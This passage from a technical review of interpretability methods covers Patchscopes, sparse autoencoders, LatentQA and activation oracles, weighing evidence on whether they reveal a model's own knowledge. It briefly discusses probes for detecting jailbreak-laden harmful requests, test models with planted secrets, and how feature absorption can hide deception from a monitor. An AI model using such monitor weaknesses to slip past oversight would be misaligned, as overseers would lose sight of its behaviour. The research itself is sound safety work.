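Accepting a correct answer from any reading layer rewards lucky guesses. To measure this effect, Li and colleagues had ordinary Llama answer each question about the invented people 32 times from the text alone, and marked the question correct if any answer was right. Llama scored 19% on both favourite sports and board games, compared with 24% and 27% for Patchscopes. Repeated guessing can therefore explain most of what looked like access to the source model's knowledge.

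Searching the output for the correct answer can also count accidental matches as successes. In a version of the test with entirely made-up facts, Patchscopes had one success on another model, Ministral 8B, but Li and colleagues found that the answer had appeared only as part of a longer word.

Results also depend on where and how strongly the state is inserted. *Prompt Compression via Activation Aggregation* (2026), which uses inserted states to shorten prompts, found that the choice of placeholder token made little difference, but accuracy fell as the insertion point moved away from the placeholder. *Auto-Patching* (2025), a method for multi-step questions, treats the source layer and the distance between the source and target layers as separate settings to test.

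In *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) show that a model's description of a direction can change with the strength at which it is inserted. They took a direction from Llama 3.1 8B that responds to code for handling events, such as a click on a button, and inserted it at three strengths. The model described it first as a small hill, then as a device that detects events, and then as a formal meeting. All three descriptions were fluent, so a reader could not tell from the text that anything was wrong. Kharlapenko and colleagues (2024) had earlier found that models describe most vectors accurately only within a narrow range of strengths, which differs from one vector to another.

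### Small trained adapters

Pepper and colleagues' remedy is to learn the mapping f while leaving the language model unchanged. They trained it on directions that already had descriptions, so that inserting a direction would make its description more likely. The smallest useful version is

f(h) = αh + b

where α is a single number that sets the strength and b is a fixed vector. The table compares mappings trained on labelled features from sparse autoencoders. A lower loss means that the model gave the correct labels a higher probability.

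| Mapping | Adjustable values | Loss on held-out features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.83 |
| αh | 1 | 4.54 |
| αh + b | 4,097 | 1.79 |
| αh + b with a rank-64 correction | 528,000 | 1.62 |
| Full matrix, Wh + b | 16.8 million | 1.74 |

The full matrix overfit in the ordinary sense, with a loss of 0.64 on its training features but 1.74 on held-out ones.

The term b accounts for about 85% of the total improvement, but it is the same for every input, so it can't by itself carry information about any particular state. When given a zero vector, the trained mapping produces generic descriptions in the style of the training labels. A large drop in loss may therefore mean mainly that the model has learned what descriptions usually look like.

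Other tests do require information from the state. Pepper and colleagues took states from prompts of the form "Tell me about [topic]" and checked whether the model's description matched the right topic more closely than any other among thousands of Wikipedia topics. A full-matrix adapter succeeded on 94% of topics it hadn't trained on, compared with about 1% without training. This is a large gain in reliability, but the source prompt names the topic, so the adapter only had to help recover something already in the input.

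The full matrix did well here because the topic states vary mainly along about 200 directions, which leaves it less room to memorise. But it transferred poorly to sparse autoencoder features. Pepper and colleagues tested the topic-trained adapters on these features by having a model write texts that matched each description and measuring how often the texts activated the feature. On two sets of features, the full matrix scored 22% and 32%, below the untrained method's 30% and 36%. The simple mapping αh + b scored 39% and 47%.

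They also looked for unstated intermediate steps. Llama 3.1 8B can complete "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of" with "Athens" without writing "Plato". Descriptions from the simple adapter named the missing step at least once for 91% of 500 such questions, compared with 56% for the untrained method. But the researchers generated 320 descriptions for every token of the question, ten at each of 32 layers. Among questions where both methods named the step, 4.3% of the adapter's descriptions contained it, compared with 0.4% without training.

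That difference is good evidence that the adapter makes the method more reliable, but weaker evidence that the source model had already retrieved Plato. Pepper and colleagues chose questions whose intermediate step the model could name when asked, so the same model, when reading a state that held only the book's title, could have supplied the author itself. Running the adapter on states from prompts that mention *The Republic* without asking about its author would help to distinguish the two explanations.

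## Sparse autoencoders and their learned features

With Patchscopes, the wording of the prompt can add content to the answer. A sparse autoencoder needs no prompt because it describes each hidden state with features from its learned dictionary. The user still has to set the size of the dictionary and the limit on active features, and these choices affect the description.

### Rebuilding a state from a few directions

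The method assumes superposition, the idea that a model represents many more concepts than its hidden states have dimensions. This is possible if each concept has its own direction and only a few concepts are active at a time. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) and a study from Anthropic were two early studies that applied the method to language models. The features learned from small transformers in these studies included ones for DNA sequences and legal terms, according to *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026). Researchers have since trained much larger sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4.

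The encoder gives every feature a strength, and the decoder adds up the feature directions in those proportions:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here h is the hidden state, z is the list of feature strengths, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The matrix W_dec is the dictionary, and each of its columns is one feature's direction. The dictionary usually has far more features than the hidden state has numbers. Korznikov and colleagues learned 73,728 features for Google's Gemma 2 2B, whose hidden states have 2,304 numbers.

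Training minimises the squared error between the state and its reconstruction. With so many features to combine, a low error alone would mean little, so training must also keep most strengths at zero. One way is the L1 penalty, which charges for the total strength:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ_j z_j

A larger λ leaves fewer features active. The TopK method instead keeps the k largest feature strengths and sets the rest to zero, so the loss is just the squared error. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) applies a TopK autoencoder with this loss to a transformer trained on neural recordings.

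Suppose a dictionary for two-dimensional states has three features: France (1, 0), Paris (0, 1) and French tourism (0.6, 0.8). For the state (1.2, 1.6), an encoder that takes the dot product of the state with each direction gets strengths of 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. TopK with k = 1 keeps only French tourism, and 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) reconstructs the state exactly. But 1.2 × France plus 1.6 × Paris gives the same state. The L1 penalty is also lower for French tourism alone (2.0λ) than for France and Paris together (2.8λ). The state alone doesn't determine whether it holds one concept or two, so the explanation depends on the sparsity rule.

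The L1 penalty also makes features look weaker than they are. With λ = 0.2, the loss for the tourism feature is (2 − z)² + 0.2z, which is lowest at z = 1.9 instead of 2. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, proposed a different encoder to reduce the problems this penalty causes.

### Concepts without a token of their own

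A feature can represent a category or a role in the text, which a ranking of single tokens cannot. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes one feature for adverbs of frequency and another for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A lens might show "often" and "sometimes" and leave the reader to guess the category. It would probably miss the citation feature, because that feature describes where a token occurs rather than what the model may output.

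The autoencoder first fits a dictionary of features to hidden states, and a language model then fits a label for each feature to a few texts. Either stage can fail without the other, so an arbitrary direction may get an accurate label, and a direction that the model uses may get a wrong one.

Critics of sparse autoencoders make three complaints. The first is overfitting, where a label or feature may fit the texts used to describe it but fail on new ones. The second is that the features may not be unique, because another dictionary could fit the same states equally well. The third is that a dictionary may work no better than simpler tools on a practical task.

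### Writing and scoring a label

Labelling usually follows the procedure that Korznikov and colleagues used. For each of 200 features, they collected up to 15 of the texts that activated it most strongly and asked GPT-4o-mini for a short description. A second copy of GPT-4o-mini then read the description and 100 other texts, half of which activated the feature, and guessed whether each text did. The label's score is the share of correct guesses, so random guessing gives 0.5. Labels for their fully trained dictionary averaged 0.90. Paulo and Belrose found a lower average of 0.72 in a similar test on a dictionary with 32,768 features from the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, and a quarter of those labels scored below 0.62.

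An average label score can also hide problems with the features that matter most. In a 2025 post on sparse autoencoders, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind imagine a dictionary in which most features each detect one pair of words, while the few others contribute nearly all of the reconstruction of the model's states. The average label score would be excellent even if the features active on most texts were unreadable. They recommend weighting each feature's score by how often the feature is active.

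### Readable features in untrained models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether high label scores show that a dictionary has found concepts the model learned. If they do, dictionaries from untrained models should score badly. The researchers compared trained Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with copies whose weights they had randomized. They kept the trained token vectors in some copies and randomized them in others. As a further control, they ran the trained model with fresh random noise in place of every token's vector, so the same token had a different vector each time it appeared. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model labelled 100 features from each dictionary.

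The noise control scored close to chance. The copies with random weights scored much closer to the trained models, and on the largest Pythia model the results overlapped. The gap between random and trained models was wider for small models, and earlier work on single-layer transformers had found a clear difference.

The features of trained and random models differed more than their scores did. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread across different tokens. The spread grew with depth in trained models but stayed low in random ones, where most features responded to only one or a few tokens. Only the trained models had features that were active on many different tokens and still matched their labels well.

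Some labels for features from random models sound much more abstract than the features themselves. One feature's strongest examples all contained the word "small", but its label covered adjectives of size and nouns described by their size. Another feature responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The Llama model described it as nouns for people or entities that possess or have authority over something.

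The scoring procedure makes it hard to notice when a label is too broad. For example, a feature might be active only on "small" but have the label "adjectives of size". Half of the test texts contain "small", so they match the label. The rest are random, and few of them will contain words like "large" or "tiny", which would expose the error. The label can therefore score almost perfectly. Adding texts that fit the label but don't activate the feature would make the test harder.

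A random transformer still carries information about its input tokens, and a dictionary can capture that information correctly, so the experiment doesn't show that the dictionaries overfit or describe the random models wrongly. However, a high label score isn't evidence of learned computation. Heap and colleagues don't claim that dictionaries from trained models contain nothing more, and they cite a chess study in which dictionaries extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones.

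### Trying features on new text

A stricter test of a label is to write new texts that match it and check whether they activate the feature. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), a language model writes varied sentences of 15 to 30 words that clearly match the label. If the feature stays inactive, the label may be too broad, or the feature may respond only to some instances of a concept that the label describes well.

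Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, separate the two possibilities by testing features without their labels. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 texts that activated a feature and asked for ten more like them. A feature's sensitivity is the fraction of the new texts that activate it. In early trials, adding the automatic label to the instructions made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. Tian, Tian and Hu suspect that some labels are too general, which is consistent with the examples from random models.

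When the test was applied to a dictionary of about one million features from Gemma 2 2B, most features did well, but some with high label scores did not. Of 1,347 features with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that responded to a fifth or fewer.

To check whether the new texts were poor imitations, Tian and colleagues asked people to judge them without knowing where they came from. The judges rated 79% of 62 generated texts that had failed to activate their features as indistinguishable from the original examples. They gave the same rating to 83% of texts that did activate the feature.

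Of the three complaints, low sensitivity is the best evidence for overfitting, because the examples that define a feature fail to predict its response to similar text. It affects about 6% of the well-labelled features if the cut-off is a sensitivity of one half. But the researchers had to exclude about four-fifths of their sample because the features were too rare or needed longer context, and the sensitivity of those features is unknown. Average sensitivity was also lower in larger dictionaries, so adding features makes the problem worse.

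### Feature absorption

One cause of low sensitivity is the training loss. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions of length 1, and the hidden state at the word "short" contains each at strength 1. Two separate features would incur an L1 penalty of 2λ. A single feature pointing halfway between them would reconstruct the state just as well at strength √2, for a penalty of only 1.41λ. Training therefore favours a "short" feature that includes the initial letter, and a "starts with S" feature that stays inactive on this word.

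In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call this feature absorption. They first showed it in artificial data with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. When one feature occurred only with another, the autoencoder's latent for it absorbed the other's direction, even though every feature was still a simple direction and rarely active.

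The same pattern also appeared in Gemma 2 2B. One feature at layer 3 seemed to detect tokens beginning with S, and scored 0.81 on a measure that combines false alarms and misses, where 1 is perfect. It was inactive on "short", but a separate feature for that word was active and contributed about as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main feature did on other words.

Switching off the "short" feature had a large effect on the model's preference for the correct first letter. After the researchers removed the letter direction from that feature, switching it off made no significant difference. The model still had the first-letter information and used it, but a reader watching the "starts with S" feature would have concluded that it didn't.

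Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones. None identified first letters as well as a linear probe. More training data would not prevent absorption, because the loss rewards it. It matters most when someone relies on a single feature to catch every case of a behaviour such as deception.

### Different seeds, different dictionaries

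Training can produce different features even when the loss is the same. Paulo and Belrose trained two autoencoders on the same MLP module of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, changing only the random starting weights. Both had 32,768 features and saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

"Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features" pairs the features of two dictionaries, trained on the same Pythia model from different random seeds, so that their total similarity is as high as possible. A pair counts as shared if the encoder and decoder directions both give the same match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (identical directions score 1 and perpendicular ones 0). By this standard, the two dictionaries shared 42% of their features, compared with 30% for dictionaries of 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B. With nine seeds on the Pythia model,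 about 35% of the features in a dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Some of the unshared features had good labels. These examples show four features from the first seed and their closest matches in the second, with label scores in brackets. Paulo and Belrose chose the first two pairs because the label scored well in one seed and badly in the other.

| Similarity | Feature in first seed | Closest match in second seed |
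|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations (0.87) | Characters inside a longer word, often in a foreign language (0.56) |
| 0.44 | Abbreviated places or institutions, usually in legal citations (0.85) | Punctuation marks (0.49) |
| 0.75 | Percent signs after numbers (0.95) | Percent signs after numbers (0.97) |
| 0.97 | Adverbs of frequency (0.94) | Adverbs of frequency (0.99) |

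Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same model with different random seeds can learn different features. This non-uniqueness can occur without overfitting, since both dictionaries may reconstruct new states well. A researcher who finds no feature for Supreme Court citations, for example, cannot conclude that the model doesn't represent them, because training with another seed might have produced one.

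How much the autoencoders disagree depends on their design and training. Agreement fell with larger dictionaries and rose with longer training. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK ones, even with similar numbers of active features. Earlier studies of GPT-2 had found over 90% agreement, but they used smaller dictionaries and no TopK rule.

More recent work suggests the features that differ between seeds matter less than their number implies. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in a new training run. Stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild the state and preserve the model's predictions. Unstable features individually had little effect and mostly responded to rare patterns of spelling or wording.

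Sparse autoencoders trained with different random seeds may learn features that span the same subspace but point in different directions within it. For example, any two perpendicular directions in a plane can describe every point in that plane, so one run may learn one pair and the next run an equally valid pair. The individual features, and the labels written for them, then partly reflect the seed.

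### Dictionaries with random parts

With artificial data, researchers can check a learned dictionary against the true features. Korznikov and colleagues generated states of 100 numbers from 3,200 known features, of which about 20 were active at a time. They gave each autoencoder the correct number of features and the correct average number of active ones. When all the true features were equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of these was BatchTopK, which shares its limit on active features across a batch of states and recovered 3 of the 3,200. The fourth design, plain TopK, recovered 99.9% of them.

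When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, every design explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true features and the other three designs recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct states well while learning the wrong features. Recovery depends on how many features there are relative to the numbers in each state. With twice as many features as numbers, instead of 32 times as many, Heap and colleagues could recover the true features almost perfectly, provided they set the L1 penalty well.

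The true features of a real model are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary dictionaries with restricted ones. The first kind kept its feature directions fixed at random values. The second had a fixed random encoder, so chance largely determined which texts activated each feature. The third could change its directions during training, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The table gives results for BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, averaged over three seeds.

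| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing accuracy with one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Directions kept near a random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Fixed random directions | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Fixed random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

For probing, the researchers chose the one feature that best separated two groups of texts, such as positive and negative reviews, and used it as a classifier. Random guessing would score 0.5. For causal editing, they moved feature strengths from one subject to another. A successful edit might make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French.

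The paper overstates its results when it concludes that the handicapped dictionaries match the trained one, with label scores of 0.87 against 0.90. Its main comparison uses whichever handicapped dictionary scores best on each measure, and no single one does well on all of them. Across three layers in two models, the trained dictionaries were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three seeds per dictionary, the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the dictionaries perform equally.

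The third kind of dictionary also had more freedom to learn than its near-random directions suggest. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a new direction perpendicular to that starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. That is large compared with the similarity of two random directions in 2,304 dimensions, which is typically only about 0.02. Still, raising the minimum similarity to 0.95, which limits the new component to about 0.31, lowered the editing score only to 0.681.

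The tests probably explain part of why the gaps are small. With 73,728 features, some will separate positive from negative reviews by chance, as with the dead salmon. The editing test trains a mask to select which features to move, and this selection may make up for a poor dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of these tests rather than of sparse autoencoders, and the evidence supports only that narrower criticism.

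### Features against ordinary probes

A dictionary could still be useful even if it is not unique and its labels are imperfect. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested for an advantage in probing by comparing classifiers trained on a few features with the standard linear probe on the whole hidden state. The comparison covered many datasets under difficult conditions, including scarce data, wrong labels and a change in the kind of text. Averaged over datasets, the feature-based probes did worse than ordinary logistic regression in each condition.

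Feature-based probes occasionally outperformed ordinary methods on individual datasets, so the team also tried combining the two. This was no more reliable than combining ordinary methods alone. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that the team was misled several times by promising results that disappeared once they found a stronger baseline.

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a narrower, more practical test. They tried to detect harmful requests to the 9-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 2, including requests with jailbreaks, which are additions meant to get around a model's refusals. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and held out 3,850 for testing, drawn from different datasets and with different jailbreaks. They expected a probe built on a few features to ignore accidental patterns in the training prompts and so work better on new ones.

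The linear probe instead transferred better than the probes built on dictionary features. It ranked harmful above harmless prompts almost perfectly, scoring 0.999 on the new set, where guessing would score 0.5. Single features did worse. Probes with five or more features came close, but they transferred less well to new kinds of prompt despite being nearly perfect on familiar ones. Training the dictionary further on chat data narrowed the gap but did not close it.

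Some of the loss came from information that the dictionary discards. A linear probe scored 0.002 lower on familiar prompts and 0.048 lower on new ones when it used reconstructed states instead of the originals. A reconstruction can look complete on familiar data but lack information that matters on other data.

These two studies show that sparse autoencoders are of little use for classification when a linear probe is available, but this doesn't mean their features are wrong. Smith and colleagues note that harmful intent may not be a single concept in the model, in which case a good dictionary would have no feature for it. Still, these findings and other negative results led the DeepMind team to give lower priority to research on improving sparse autoencoders.

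### The case for keeping them

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected to the conclusion in a reply to the post, arguing that even a perfect dictionary might not help a sparse probe generalise. He therefore thinks the experiment tests an assumption about classifiers more than it tests the dictionary. He thinks a fairer test would let people read the labels of the features a classifier relies on and remove the features that shouldn't matter. The DeepMind team came to partly share his doubt that an ideal dictionary should have won, but they still see the large gap as evidence against the method.

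Defenders of sparse autoencoders mainly argue that the learned features can reveal properties nobody thought to look for, whereas a probe is trained to detect a property chosen in advance. In DeepMind's project, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, and the team realised that only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected the data, which also removed a false cue that the linear probe might have learned. The comparison between the probe and the features therefore somewhat understates the features' value.

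But Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws in datasets without using a dictionary, by looking at the texts that a linear probe scored highest. Marks points to a case where ordinary probes seem less suitable. He and his colleagues had earlier removed gender-related features from a classifier that guessed people's professions partly from gender, without needing examples labelled by gender. Later work showed that deleting gendered words from the text also did well. Marks accepts that this makes the result less impressive, but expects harder cases where no such shortcut exists. Another commenter doubts that such cases would arise often, since one could usually make the missing examples.

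Better designs might fix some of the faults. DeepMind's team credits Matryoshka autoencoders in particular, which arrange features in a hierarchy, with substantial progress on absorption. The team also added a penalty for features that are active too often. This removed most of the features active on more than about a tenth of tokens, many of which had been unreadable, but made reconstruction slightly worse. Progress on one fault may not carry over to another. On Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, Matryoshka was among the three designs that recovered 7% to 9% of the true features. On a second artificial benchmark with related features, it recovered the fewest of the four designs. TopK recovered the most in both tests, but on Gemma its lead over its handicapped versions was no clearer than the other designs' leads over theirs.

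Causal experiments give defenders stronger support than labels do, because they show that a direction affects the model. The absorption study, for example, traced the model's knowledge of a first letter to part of one feature. But an effect on the output doesn't show that the dictionary found the model's own units. On layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B, trained dictionaries scored about 0.51 for editing, and the handicapped ones scored between 0.49 and 0.51. Wu and colleagues (2025) found that simple baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders at steering, which means pushing a model's behaviour in a chosen direction.

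In the seed experiments by Gerasimov and colleagues, features that reappeared in other runs carried most of the signal that affects predictions. This suggests that they are better candidates for an intervention than features found only once. Checking whether a feature reappears requires at least one more dictionary. Training one took about 12 hours on a single GPU for the Gemma and Llama models in the random-baseline study.

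## Decoders trained to answer questions, and whose knowledge they report

A sparse autoencoder lists the features active in a hidden state, but users can't ask it questions. Patchscopes lets them ask questions, but the model that answers usually hasn't been trained to read inserted states. LatentQA and activation oracles train a language model as a decoder, using hidden states paired with questions and answers. The training answers come from the text that the target model read, so the decoder may learn to recover that text and answer from its own knowledge. Its answers would then reveal little about the target model.

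### LatentQA

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, proposed both the task of answering open-ended questions about hidden states and a way of training a model to do it. Pan and colleagues build the training data and the decoder in four steps:

1. Put an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, in front of an ordinary user message.
2. Have GPT write questions and answers about the instruction. For "What is the assistant's tone?", the answer might be "Formal and professional".
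3. Run the target model on the whole prompt and record its hidden states at one layer.
4. Insert those states into a copy of the target model, add the question, and adjust the copy's weights to make the answer more likely.

Some training examples use states from the instruction. Others use only states from the user's message, or from the message and the model's reply, so the decoder has to detect the instruction's effect on these later states.

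The abstract of *LatentQA* describes the dataset as "pseudo-labeled". Each answer is true of the prompt, but nobody has checked that the inserted states contain that information. Suppose 40% of the training instructions ask for a formal tone, no other tone is as common, and a particular state retains nothing about tone. The training loss for such states is lowest when the decoder gives "formal" a probability of 40%. A decoder that always writes its most probable answer will then answer "formal", a definite claim based only on how common formal instructions were in training.

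*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) raises the same concern, arguing that the answers to LatentQA's questions are often hard to retrieve from the states, so training may reward guessing and encourage little beyond reconstructing the source text.

### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, kept this approach but trained on a wider range of tasks. An activation oracle is usually a copy of the target model with a small set of added trainable weights. Its prompt contains the number of the layer that the states came from, one question mark as a placeholder for each state, and the user's question. After the oracle's second layer, the method adds each inserted state v to the oracle's own state h at the matching placeholder:

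h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here ‖·‖ is a vector's length, so the added vector always has the same length as h. If h is (3, 4), which has length 5, and v is (0, 20), the formula adds (0, 5) and gives (3, 9). If v is (0, 2) instead, the result is the same. The user therefore doesn't have to choose a strength, a choice that could change the description in Patchscopes. However, the oracle receives the same input for a strong state as for a weak one that points the same way.

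The training set has about a million examples of three kinds:

| Task | Examples | States inserted | Required output |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompts | 64,000 | States from LatentQA's conversations | Answers about the assistant's instructions |
| Classification | 336,000 | One or more states from near the end of a text | Yes or no, for example to "Is this sentiment positive?" |
| Context prediction | 600,000 | One state or a run of consecutive states | The tokens just before or just after them |

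Context prediction needs no labels, so any text can serve as training data. The oracle predicts up to 20 tokens according to the paper's main text, or up to 50 according to its appendix. It never receives the states of the tokens it predicts, which Karvonen and colleagues say forces it to rely on information in the states it does receive. But in half of these examples the oracle must predict the preceding tokens, which trains it to reconstruct earlier text from traces of that text in later states.

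Adding these tasks improved results beyond the training data. The researchers compared an untrained model, one trained on system prompts alone, one that also trained on classification, and one trained on all three tasks. Across twelve combinations of model and test, including tests on models with planted secrets, training on all three tasks gave the highest score in ten and came within the margin of error of the best score in the other two.

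The full mixture also contained more examples, so the team cut it to 400,000 examples and compared it with 400,000 examples of the first two tasks. The reduced mixture still did better on most tests of Qwen3-8B, even though context prediction made up 60% of it and left fewer question-and-answer examples. The full million-example mixture did best overall, so both variety and quantity seem to help.

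The unseen tasks included seven kinds of yes/no question, such as whether a text was in a given language or whether a headline was about Barack Obama. Untrained models scored near chance, perhaps because they were sensitive to how the prompt was written. The oracles did clearly better, so they could answer kinds of question they had not trained on. But anyone who reads the text can answer these questions, so the results don't show that the oracles learned anything about the target model beyond the text that model had read.

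### How well the text alone does

Li and colleagues studied whether verbalizers convey privileged information, which neither the input nor prompting would reveal. If a decoder is given hidden states from a text about the United States and answers that the currency is the dollar, it may have extracted the dollar from those hidden states, or it may have extracted only the country and supplied the currency from its own training.

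The first experiment used six kinds of factual question. Llama 3.1 8B was both the target and the verbalizer, and an answer counted as correct if the right words appeared in its first 20 tokens. For comparison, the same model received the source text and the question but no hidden states. The last column of the table comes from a second experiment, in which the model answered from text reconstructed from the hidden states.

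| Question | LatentQA decoder | Patchscopes | Source text only | Reconstructed text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Food's country of origin | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Athlete's position | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Product's company | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Star's constellation | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
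| Average | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The trained decoder and the source text tied on average. On Mistral's Ministral 8B, the source text scored 0.68, the decoder 0.61, and Patchscopes 0.27.

Llama's decoder did significantly better than the text on the two questions about athletes. This could be a sign of privileged information, but it could also reflect the 20-token limit, which favours the decoder's shorter answers. On Ministral, the decoder did worse than the text on sports, scoring 0.78 against 0.83.

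The Patchscopes scores are less stable than they appear in the table. When Li and colleagues reran the Llama test on one processor after another instead of in parallel, the average rose from 0.38 to 0.49, still well below the text-only score.

For the second experiment, the team trained a model to turn hidden states back into the text that produced them, using 8.8 million passages from a web-search dataset. Given every token's hidden state at layer 15, the model reconstructed new texts almost exactly, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences two texts share. An ordinary Llama given only these reconstructions averaged 0.64, the same as with the original text.

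A single state gave much rougher reconstructions, with a BLEU score of 13 at best. Given the last state of "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005", the model wrote "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005". It kept the kind of event and the year but replaced the stadium with a more famous one. Answers based on the better single-state reconstructions averaged about 0.3, somewhat below the 0.38 for Patchscopes. But the Patchscopes score came from attempts at every reading layer, and with one source layer and one reading layer, Patchscopes averaged about 0.1.

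As with any text-only baseline, a tie shows only that the answers could come from the input. Li and colleagues rightly conclude that such tests can reveal whether the states preserve information about the input, but not whether the target model has added anything to it. Determining whether a decoder found its answer in the state or recalled it requires questions for which the two sources would give different answers.

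### Invented people

One can ask such questions about the invented people that Li and colleagues used to test Patchscopes. Their dataset, PersonaQA, has 72 of these people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. The team generated 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each person and trained target models, but not the decoder, on these texts.

The data came in three versions. In the original, the attributes match what the name suggests, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan, eats biryani and plays cricket. In the shuffled version, he comes from France, eats Argentine barbecue and skis. Everything in the fictional version is made up, including people such as Gravos Brixuna of Veloria, who plays Zephyrball. Each target model received only "My name is" followed by a name, and the decoder answered questions about that person.

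| Attribute | Text only, original | Decoder, original | Decoder, shuffled | Decoder, fictional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Food | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Drink | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Music genre | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Sport | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Board game | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Most of the decoder's score on the original version depended on the name hinting at the country, not on the target model's new knowledge, even though the decoder did better than the text alone. In the shuffled version, where the name no longer gave that hint, accuracy fell from 0.72 to 0.03.

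Li and colleagues then scored the decoder's answers about the shuffled target model against the original attributes, which that model had never learned. Accuracy for country was 0.94. Although the target model had learned that Aziz was French, the decoder nearly always answered with a country that fit his name.

They conclude that the decoder relied on its own knowledge. But the target and the decoder both started from Llama 3.1 8B, and teaching the target that Aziz is French may not have removed the link between his name and Pakistan. The state at his name might still have encoded Pakistan, in which case the decoder read it correctly. The experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations. Neither explains why the decoder named the original countries more accurately from the shuffled target (0.94) than from the target that had learned them (0.72).

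The states may also not have contained the missing facts at all. Processing "My name is Mohammad Aziz" probably doesn't require a model to retrieve his favourite drink. When asked directly, the target model trained on fictional people gave their attributes correctly 50% to 92% of the time, depending on the attribute. This confirms that its weights stored the facts, but it may have retrieved them only when a question required them.

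The zeros for fictional people may have another cause. Ordinary Llama was never trained on the word "Zephyrball", so the decoder would have had to spell out an unfamiliar name from the state. A decoder that correctly detected an unknown ball game but could not spell its name would still have scored zero.

### Testing for facts that the target model lacks

If a verbalizer's answers come from its own training, it should state facts the target model never learned. Li and colleagues tested this with a larger set of 200 fictional people and at most ten possible values for each attribute. They trained the verbalizer on facts about 160 of these people before training it on LatentQA. It then read states from either a target model trained on all 200 people or ordinary Llama, which was trained on none of them. They also trained linear probes on the states of the model trained on all 200.

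| Attribute | Decoder, target knows | Decoder, target doesn't | Patchscopes, target knows | Patchscopes, target doesn't | Probe, target knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Food | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Drink | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Music genre | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Sport | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
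| Board game | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.25 |

Li and colleagues argue that a faithful verbalizer would score 0 when the target model doesn't know the person, and they take the higher scores as evidence that the verbalizer states its own knowledge. But a verbalizer that has learned the ten possible values can guess among them. Random guesses would be right 10% of the time, and always naming the most common value would do at least as well. The paper doesn't report how common that value was, so we can't tell how much of each score comes from guessing.

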